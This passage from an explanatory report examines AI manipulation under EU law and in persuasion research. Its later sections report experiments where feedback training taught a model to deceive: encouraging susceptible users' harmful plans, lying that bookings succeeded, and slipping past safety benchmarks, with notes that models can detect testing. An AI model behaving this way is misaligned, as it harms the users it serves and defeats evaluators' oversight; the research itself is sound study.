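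Samwald and colleagues require companies to define the tiers by capability and allow them to add propensities. A company could therefore list a tendency to manipulate as a source of risk and still set tiers that measure only skill. A model that manipulates persistently but with mediocre skill might then stay below every tier, as with Google's threshold. The Code partly remedies this by requiring the final decision to take account of everything the company learned in its analysis, including any tests of the model's tendencies.

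The rules on testing are better balanced. Testers have to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, which can mean using a version with few safeguards. They also have to match the setting in which the company expects people to use it. For a model that will sell investments, this would presumably mean testing with a sales company's instructions and tools. The Code also asks for outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

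Companies must keep monitoring a model after release. If it causes serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, they must report this to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that the model was involved. A company could therefore have to report a single user's breakdown, even though the definition of harmful manipulation is about whole populations and powerful people.

### Sorting scenarios by how people are exposed

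The Code leaves it to each company to decide which manipulation scenarios to write. Signatories discussed this with the Commission on 27 March 2026, at the third meeting of the taskforce set up for them. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, an account by a civil society project on digital policy, describes a discussion of how to forecast future capabilities and identify manipulation scenarios. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies the behaviour of AI systems, proposed sorting the scenarios by how people are exposed to the model:

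- in a chatbot;
- in a third-party application built on the model;
- through an AI agent, which acts on someone's behalf;
- through content that someone disseminates.

The route is independent of the four placements, since a fraudster could use any of these routes, and so could a model with a tendency to manipulate. But the route does affect who can notice the manipulation. A developer that runs its own chatbot can study whole conversations. If another company has built the application, that company writes the instructions and knows what it is selling, while the developer may see only fragments. An agent might send a pushy email to a stranger who never agreed to deal with an AI system. Someone who reads a generated article has no conversation with the model, so a test of how the model treats its users would reveal little about the danger to that reader.

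Sorting by exposure therefore helps a company choose tests and safeguards without first arguing about intent, but it doesn't explain why the model manipulates. Two third-party applications could show users the same false deadline, one because its owner ordered it and the other because the model learned to do so in training. Fixing the first would require changing the owner's instructions, while fixing the second would require changing the model.

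The taskforce met again on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office explained how data on the use of released models can complement tests before release. For manipulation, some companies would rather rely on monitoring than on tests before release. The AI Office also discussed clauses that let a company take more risk because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe, and said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances.

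### Article 5: which techniques the law bans

Article 5 has banned certain manipulative AI systems in the EU since 2 February 2025. The current text, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets these conditions in point (a):

- the system uses subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- the objective or the effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision;
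- this leads people to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- the result causes significant harm to them, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

Capability is not among these conditions. An investment chatbot that won a customer over with accurate figures would not break the rule, however persuasive it was, because it would have used none of the banned techniques. A system that spread a false belief would fall under the ban only if it also affected someone's decisions, whereas the Code covers the distortion of beliefs in itself.

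Point (b) bans systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic circumstances. The system must also materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm, but it need not use any particular technique. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes the two bans as complementary in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. Point (b) comes closer to treating manipulation as an interaction failure, because whether a system breaks the rule depends partly on who is using it. For example, the same sales pitch could be lawful with a wealthy investor but unlawful with a pensioner in debt.

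The frightened saver in the earlier example may still have no protection under either ban. Her chatbot repeatedly agreed with her, and it is debatable whether agreement is a manipulative technique. Fear of inflation is not one of the vulnerabilities in point (b), unless it comes from her age or economic situation. The Commission does not treat a product as unlawful just because it is engaging or affectionate. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the Commission's examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm include companion chatbots that use no manipulative practices.

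### Why "objective, or the effect" matters

The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but "the objective, or the effect" suggests otherwise. If the effect alone is enough, a regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company wanted to distort customers' decisions. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reads the Commission's guidelines this way. According to its summary, the system itself can use manipulative techniques even if no human designed or used it to do so, and nobody needs to have intended harm.

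Under this reading, the managers of the sales-trained chatbot could not escape the ban by showing that they never asked for invented deadlines. Courts would also not have to decide whether software can have intentions, a question on which philosophers disagree. The drawback is that the word "purposefully" then adds little to the ban. Perhaps it means that the technique must be of a kind that works by influencing people, rather than a misleading answer that the system gave by accident. A company facing a ban on its product could well argue for a stricter reading.

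The guidelines would not settle such a dispute. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, adds in *Prohibited practices* that authorities must assess each case individually.

### Whom Article 5 binds

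Article 5 prohibits placing a manipulative system on the market, putting it into service or using it. It therefore binds the provider, who supplies the system under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. The provider of a sales chatbot may not be the company that developed the model inside it.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* assign responsibilities according to who has control. Providers must not supply systems that are reasonably likely "to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited way, which covers both propensity and misuse. For a general-purpose chatbot, the Commission expects safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use and clear instructions, as far as these are feasible and proportionate. Deployers must not bypass the safeguards, and a deployer who uses a system for manipulation is liable even if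 the provider's terms forbid it.

The Act leaves gaps both before and after a system is released. Before release, developers may experiment with techniques that would be unlawful in a consumer product, and scientists may study how people respond to deceptive AI. This exemption is useful because testing for manipulation requires producing some, but it does not cover trials in real-world conditions. After release, the deployer's duties do not apply to private individuals acting for purely personal reasons. A man who has a chatbot write guilt-tripping messages to his former partner would probably not be a deployer, although the European Commission does not count criminal activity as purely personal. The chatbot's provider is bound by the Act whether or not he is a deployer.

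Lawmakers amended Article 5 in July 2026 but did not change either manipulation ban. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

Lawmakers might have written the manipulation rule like the new bans. A provider breaks the new bans if the system is meant to produce such material, or if it foreseeably does so and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using the system for that purpose, so accidental generation doesn't count. The European Union also says developers may still build the underlying technical capability. The new bans thus treat the provider's part as a question of design and the deployer's part as misuse. The manipulation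 bans don't make this distinction, so a bank that unknowingly ran a high-pressure chatbot could fall under them because of the effect on its customers.

### Two expert classifications

Expert bodies also classify manipulation, though their categories create no legal duties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review for governments chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts influence and manipulation under malicious use. Risks to human autonomy, such as growing dependence on AI companions and a decline in critical thinking, come under systemic risks.

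The split separates people who manipulate others with AI from the gradual effects of ordinary use, which often have no culprit. The sales-trained chatbot does not clearly fit either category. No malicious person directed it, but its false deadlines are more than a side effect of people relying too much on AI. Someone who read only the part on malicious use could also conclude that manipulation requires a manipulator with a plan.

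The *AI Risk Repository* from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Peter Slattery and colleagues first published in 2024, collects risks from many earlier classifications. It divides the subject further:

- disinformation, fraud and targeted manipulation come under malicious actors;
- overreliance and loss of autonomy come under human-computer interaction;
- the ability to persuade and manipulate comes under AI system safety, as one of the dangerous capabilities.

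The repository also records separately whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether the risk is intentional, and whether it arises before or after release. This improves on a single list because readers don't have to infer a risk's cause from its subject. The fraudster's scheme is easy to enter as human, intentional and after release. The frightened saver's case is harder to classify because she and the chatbot produced the result together. The repository has an "other" category for cases that are neither clearly human nor clearly AI, but using it would record only that the cause is unclear, when it is joint.

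### An attempt that fails

Suppose the sales chatbot tells a customer that an offer closes tonight. She checks the fund's website, finds no deadline and keeps her savings where they are. The chatbot caused process harm by trying to mislead her, but it caused no outcome harm.

Article 5 gives her little protection on these facts alone, because she lost nothing and made no decision she would otherwise have avoided. But a regulator would look at the whole system. If the chatbot uses the same trick on everyone and some customers are reasonably likely to lose their savings, the fact that one customer was unharmed doesn't make it lawful. The regulator would not have to wait for a victim, since likely harm is enough.

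The Article refers to "causing" people to take a decision, so a strict reader could insist that somebody must actually have taken one. Stevens & Bolton describe a looser test in the guidelines, under which the technique needs a likely causal link to the *potential* for distorted behaviour. Even on this reading, a chatbot that tried hard to manipulate people but almost never succeeded would probably be lawful. The ban covers harmful outcomes and the risk of them, but does not prohibit manipulation as a wrong in itself.

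The Code gives more weight to failed attempts at manipulation. If a model invents deadlines during a test, that is evidence of a harmful tendency, even if the test subject doesn't believe them. After a model's release, the Code requires companies to consider "near misses", cases where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A failed attempt to manipulate a central banker might qualify, but a failed attempt to manipulate one customer is unlikely to.

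### Small harms to millions of people

Suppose a shopping assistant uses a false warning to sell ten million people delivery insurance they don't need, at five euros each. Together they lose €50 million, but five euros is too little for most of them to complain about.

The assistant deceives people and changes what they buy, but it is unclear whether the harm is significant enough for Article 5. Point (a) mentions significant harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could argue that the €50 million should be counted as a whole. The company could reply that ten million trivial losses do not add up to significant harm, and that the word "significant" is meant to keep ordinary sales tricks out of a ban on the worst practices. Recital 29 of the Act refers to harms that accumulate over time, which helps the regulator more where the same person loses a little every week than where each customer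 pays once.

Point (b) protects vulnerable people, yet it is harder to use than point (a) because it requires significant harm to the person or to another person and does not mention harm to a group. If the assistant deceived a million people in debt into paying five euros each, the regulator might have a stronger case under point (a), for the deception, than under point (b), for exploiting their poverty.

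The false warning about lost parcels seems a poor fit for the Code, despite the scale of the scheme. The Code treats the number of users as a source of risk and covers the targeting of large populations, but the AI Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities, which the warning doesn't require. The Code is better suited to a subtler version, in which a very capable model works out separately what would worry each of the ten million customers.

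Ordinary consumer law is probably the easier route. The European Commission confirms that consumer law still applies to AI systems alongside the Act. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits misleading claims that are likely to change what an average consumer buys, and does not require the harm to be significant.

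## Manipulation as a capability

To treat manipulation as a capability is to treat a very persuasive model as dangerous before anyone has misused it and before it has misbehaved. The case for capability thresholds, such as the one in Google's framework, rests on three premises:

- at some level of persuasive power, a model makes severe harm possible;
- a developer can measure whether a model has reached that level before releasing it;
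- the developer can tie safeguards to that level, and those safeguards will prevent the harm.

Developers borrowed this reasoning from weapons and cyberattacks, where all three premises are fairly plausible. Experiments with more than 80,000 people now make it possible to check how well the premises hold for persuasion.

### How persuasion joined weapons and cyberattacks

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, and "persuasion and manipulation". A model has this last capability if it is good at shaping people's beliefs, even towards untrue ones, and can get people to do things they would not otherwise do, including unethical acts. The paper is concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage,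 or serious disruption of the social and political order, such as a significant erosion of public discourse.

They recommended testing both whether a model can cause such harm and whether it has the propensity to. But they also proposed a simple rule that treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. This assumption lets a developer act on a capability result alone, without showing that a propagandist plans to use the model or that the model would manipulate anyone unprompted. A worrying result could lead the developer to pause training, restrict or cancel the release, or guard the model better against theft.

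The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by an industry body on its members' practices, describes three common ways to test for dangerous capabilities:

- compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe;
- check for a specific skill whose absence has held attackers back, such as laboratory technique;
- simulate a large part of an attack and see how much the model helps.

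The report is about weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, so anyone who wants to test persuasion has to adapt these methods.

### What uplift means

Uplift is the difference a model makes compared with a baseline. In a simulated biological attack, for example, some novices work through the steps with the model and others without it. If 10% succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

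For persuasion, the result depends heavily on the baseline, because people already have other ways to change minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models moved people's views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something non-political. Elite debaters moved them by about 8. A campaign with no persuaders of its own would gain about 13 points per conversation from using the model, while one that could hire champion debaters would gain fewer than 5. The second campaign might still be able to hold many more conversations with the model's help, since a few dozen debaters can hold only a limited number.

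The uplift can disappear when the baseline changes. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compares a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three policy issues, and finds the chatbot no more persuasive. Such conflicting results are common in this research. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pools studies comparing models with human persuaders, finds that study context explains much of the variation. A persuasiveness score therefore means little unless the tester states the baseline and the setting.

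### What makes a model persuasive

The largest set of experiments appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. They instructed each model to persuade the participant. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

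The average condition moved people by 9.4 points. Conversation itself helped, since talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that it had written. The researchers then estimated separately how much each of several changes added:

| Change | Points gained | Starting from |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 | 8.6 |
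| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open-source models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, leading companies' models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The first row shows the effect of model scale. The effect was clear among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. They found no reliable link with scale among the companies' own models, probably because each company does its later training, known as post-training, differently. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in post-training.

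The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added almost nothing to their persuasiveness.

Personalisation increased persuasion much less than many people had feared. The researchers gave models the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on details such as age and party, but no method added more than a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear benefit from interaction either, which conflicts with the *Science* result.

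Factual claims explain much of the pattern. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and instructing models to use evidence worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to the listener's morals. But the claims became less accurate as their number grew. Across the study, 81% of claims were accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the researchers told it to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American, in *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, that a model starts making things up when it runs out of accurate evidence.

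Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the best model, prompt, training and personalisation. The effect would be 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of the model's claims would be inaccurate.

### Voters, quiz takers and champion debaters

Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could sway voters in real elections and published the results in *Nature*. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), a Cornell University account of the research, reports that more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump two months before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier election studies. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris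 voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

The models were polite and relied mostly on evidence, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. A shift of a few points may not change a vote. In the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the political scientist Lisa Argyle said that the American chatbots made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate.

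Questions of political opinion have no correct answer, so these studies cannot show directly whether a model made anyone's judgement worse. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz instead. In the quiz, 888 people answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

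Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. People who worked alone were right 70% of the time. Accuracy fell to 55% when Claude argued for wrong answers, and to 62% when humans did. Claude was also better than the humans at helping, and raised accuracy to 82% when it argued for the right answers. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 showed no overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first experiment, though it misled people more often.

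The human persuaders in that study were ordinary online workers. In the 2026 study already mentioned, Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much stronger persuaders, namely debaters and professional canvassers. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

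| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then used about 50% more claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it used about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters.

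The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser. Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

### A threshold or a slope?

A threshold makes sense for biological weapons because the work includes steps that an amateur either can or cannot complete. If a model gets amateurs past the hardest step, many more people can build the weapon. In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, more computing power, more claims and better training each add a few points, and there is no known level at which persuasion suddenly becomes far more dangerous.

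The amount of harm also depends on how many people talk to the model, which a developer cannot learn by testing the model alone. If one voter in fifty chats with a campaign's bot and each of them moves 10 points, the average across the electorate shifts by 0.2 points. A bot half as persuasive that reaches one voter in five shifts the average by 1 point. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure tends to vary far more than persuasiveness, so exposure may matter more for mass persuasion.

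Defenders of a threshold can reply that regulators often set limits on risks that rise gradually. The risk of a crash rises steadily with each drink, yet a legal limit for drivers is still useful. This is a fair point, but it makes the threshold a policy choice that whoever sets it has to defend. In written conversation, models have already surpassed human experts, so a company that set its threshold at superiority to experts would have to apply its strongest safeguards to chatbots that the public is already using.

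The ability to run a campaign without people is a better candidate for a threshold than persuasive strength alone, because it is easier to argue that some level of this ability enables severe harm. Anthropic's tiers for influence campaigns follow this approach. The need for human labour has always limited fraud and propaganda, and a model that removes this limit changes who can attempt them, much as a model with laboratory skills would change who can attempt dangerous laboratory work.

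### Manipulation or persuasion by facts?

Most of these experiments measure only how much people change their minds, so they cannot distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. Participants in the election study at least knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the influence was not hidden.

Some tests do not distinguish manipulation from persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of recent models, counts any significant shift in opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation". By that measure, six models succeeded in 82% to 99% of attempts.

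It would be too generous, though, to call the influence in these studies rational just because the models used facts. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could barely tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The researchers offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people:

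- each claim adds a little weight to the case;
- a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing;
- people take the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

Their data cannot show whether people weigh each claim or respond to the sheer number of claims. If they weigh each claim, the model is persuading them rationally, at least when the claims are true. Relying on the number of claims is a mental shortcut, and persuasion that works through it is much closer to manipulation.

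There is little evidence that lying itself makes a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information in the *Science* study, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The quiz experiment comes closest to measuring manipulation, because Claude pretended to help people while steering them to answers that cost them money. Even then, it misled them less than half the time.

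Defenders of capability tests can argue that the distinction between persuasion and manipulation matters less for severe harm. A propagandist who can flood voters with plausible claims does damage whether or not this counts as manipulation. Defenders can also treat a persuasion score as an upper limit on manipulation, since a model that cannot change anyone's mind cannot successfully manipulate anyone. But that limit applies only to the kind of influence the test covers. A model that scores low in a nine-minute chat about housing policy might still, in a companion app, be good at making a lonely user feel guilty for leaving.

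### How much of the ability belongs to the model?

A capability test before release assumes that the model's ability is fairly stable. For persuasion, the evidence of such stability is mixed. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the estimated gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. In the same *Science* study, choosing the most persuasive reply made a small open-source model at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The 2026 study showed that limiting length and speed can remove the AI's advantage over expert humans without changing the model.

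The usual answer is that testers should find the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. Anyone set on changing minds will write good prompts and train the model further, so a tester should use those methods too. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated 15.9 points for all the methods combined, which is a better guide to capability than the 9.4 points of the average condition. On this view, the ability belongs to the model together with the best methods available at the time.

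That answer is right, but it means the test result can quickly become outdated. Outsiders may find a better method after release, and the developer may update the model. Shevlane and colleagues already recommended further evaluation after release for these reasons. Their recommendation matters more than usual for persuasion, because so much of the ability comes from methods that are easy to change.

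The same findings cast doubt on the industry's simplest test, which compares a new model with an older one on general benchmarks. A model that is weaker overall will usually be less useful to someone building a weapon, but it may still be more persuasive. GPT-4.5 is probably much larger than GPT-4o, yet in the *Science* study it changed people's minds less than the newer version of GPT-4o did. Developers need to test persuasion directly to know how persuasive a model is.

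### From a paid chat to lasting change

Much of the effect fades. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third remained in the American election study. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the 2026 study again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

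A shift of a few points that lasts for months after a single short chat is still remarkable. Manipulation also doesn't always need a lasting effect. A campaign can time its conversations for the last week before an election, and a fraud victim has to believe the story only until the transfer goes through. Fading matters more for the slower danger that a model might change what a population believes, since that would probably take repeated conversations.

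Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated AI persuasion build up or whether people grow wary. The quiz experiment gives some support for wariness. Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with each question. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less afterwards. But those people could compare ten answers within one session, whereas a voter who hears a false claim about immigration may never find out that it was false.

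Persuasion by chatbot also depends on people agreeing to talk. The experimenters paid their participants, and few voters will choose to spend a quarter of an hour arguing about policy with a campaign's chatbot. But many people already discuss politics with general-purpose assistants, so whoever controls one of those has an audience. A short experiment can show fairly well how one conversation affects someone who agrees to have it, but it cannot yet predict the effect on an electorate.

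### What developers would have to do

If manipulation is a capability, the developer is mainly responsible, because the model already has the ability when deployers and users get it. Only the developer has access before release, can test a version that does not refuse, and can decide to hold the model back.

The evidence also indicates what a serious test would include:

- a version of the model with few refusals, the best-known prompts and some training for persuasion;
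- real people, not simulated ones;
- a comparison with a realistic alternative, such as an advertisement or a skilled human, as well as a control group;
- true and false positions, so that the test shows whether the model can mislead people;
- a follow-up after some months.

This is slow and expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each group of human persuaders in their 2026 study, and collected the data over seven months. A company that releases a new model every few months could not wait for a follow-up each time. It could run a smaller test before release and use the long-term results to interpret later tests, as long as it left a margin for error.

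The safeguards that go with a capability threshold are limits on access and protection of the model's weights. Both are harder to apply to persuasion than to weapons. A company loses few legitimate customers by refusing to explain how to culture a pathogen, but it can hardly refuse to supply facts in favour of a policy, and a health charity may want the same persuasive skill as a propagandist. Checks on customers and limits on mass messaging are more promising because they restrict scale without requiring the company to judge every argument. Shorter replies would probably help too, but would make the chatbot less informative.

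Protecting model weights does nothing about open-source models, and the small one in the *Science* study was as persuasive as a leading company's model from less than a year earlier. Supporters of protecting weights can answer that the strongest models are still ahead and are the ones worth guarding. Persuasion data may be worth guarding too, since the small model could not have caught up without tens of thousands of conversations showing which replies changed people's minds. The UK's AI Security Institute, which supported the 2026 study, does not share such transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models.

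## Manipulation as a propensity

A model's propensity to manipulate is how often it manipulates people in ordinary use. The persuasion experiments don't measure this, because they test how far models can move people when researchers tell them to. A model with such a tendency has most likely acquired it in training, so the developer is best placed to find the cause and remove it. Simulations and one well-documented product release provide good evidence that training can produce the tendency. There is much less evidence on how often current models manipulate people, because results vary widely with the test conditions and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

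### Four conditions

The most important condition is what the model's instructions ask it to achieve. For an investment chatbot, there are four main possibilities:

| Condition | Example of an instruction | What a manipulative reply suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasive goal | Answer questions about savings | A habit from training |
| Innocent goal | Encourage customers to keep an emergency fund | Use of unfair means for a good end |
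| Covert goal | Steer customers towards one fund without telling them | Readiness to put the company's interests above the customer's |
| Explicit order | Tell customers that the offer closes tonight, although it doesn't | Obedience to a harmful instruction |

Manipulation without a persuasive goal is the clearest evidence of a propensity, because nothing in the instructions calls for influence. An explicit order to manipulate mainly tests whether the model refuses, which matters more for misuse. A covert goal partly tests both, because the instruction requires some concealment but the model decides whether to add false deadlines or guilt trips. Since a model may do well under one condition and badly under another, a buyer learns very little from a claim that it manipulates people in 5% of conversations unless the condition is stated.

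*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's score in a given context as the share of scenarios in that context in which the model takes a harmful option. The scenarios concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical security, and models that copy or spread themselves, not manipulation, but the scores depended heavily on context. OpenAI's o3 took the harmful option in about 2% of scenarios without pressure. Under the highest pressure, the average across all the models was 46.9%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the harmful tool had an alarming name and 59.3% when the same tool had a bland one, although the warnings about its consequences were identical.

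Conditions also matter for estimating how much manipulation a model will cause in use. The expected number of manipulative conversations is

n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …

where each n is the number of conversations under one condition and each r is the model's rate under that condition. Suppose a model manipulates customers in 0.1% of conversations with no persuasive goal and in 40% of those with a covert sales goal. If one conversation in a hundred has such a goal, then 100,000 conversations will include about 99 manipulative ones without a sales goal and 400 with one. A tester who tried only the ordinary setting would miss four fifths of the problem.

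### How training can teach manipulation

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its chat models. Most of the process is common in the industry:

1. The developer starts with a model that has learned from a vast amount of text. That text includes sales patter, flattery and guilt trips, so the model can already produce them.
2. The developer trains the model to imitate good answers written by humans or by other models.
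3. The model writes new answers to many prompts, and the developer scores them with several reward signals. These may cover whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.
4. The developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, then repeats the cycle.

Manipulation can enter at the third step if part of the score depends on how a person reacts. Suppose a sales chatbot happens to write that an offer closes tonight, and the customer buys. The answer scores well, so the next version mentions deadlines slightly more often, and more of those answers can then score well. After enough rounds, the chatbot habitually mentions deadlines, although nobody chose that behavior.

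This tendency develops only if manipulation earns a higher total reward than honesty often enough. That may not happen, because customers who discover the lie may give the chatbot a bad rating, or another reward signal may penalise false statements.

### Training on the approval of simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether this happens. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, much as a company might use thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. They did this in four settings:

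| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes replies that support it | Encourage the user and leave out the dangers |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this and dislikes hearing about errors | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Play down the drawbacks so that the user goes ahead |
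| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, one of which was more than three times as large.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth, so the researchers then made only some users susceptible. The descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

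This targeting follows from the reward. The model gets the most approval by encouraging only the susceptible users, because honesty would lose their approval and encouragement would get bad ratings from the independent users.

### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety-training data into every round. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell very little. The models did score better on standard safety benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those would have thought the remedy was working.

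They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This is harder to detect, since a good travel agent might mention the weather too.

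Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change in the models. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy model scored no differently from the original. It could pass without recognising that it was being tested, because the test questions did not resemble the conversations in which it had learned to misbehave.

The experiments involved no real people, conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. The results therefore show that training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial training does. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users giving this kind of feedback would be enough to produce such manipulation. They also cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback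 led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

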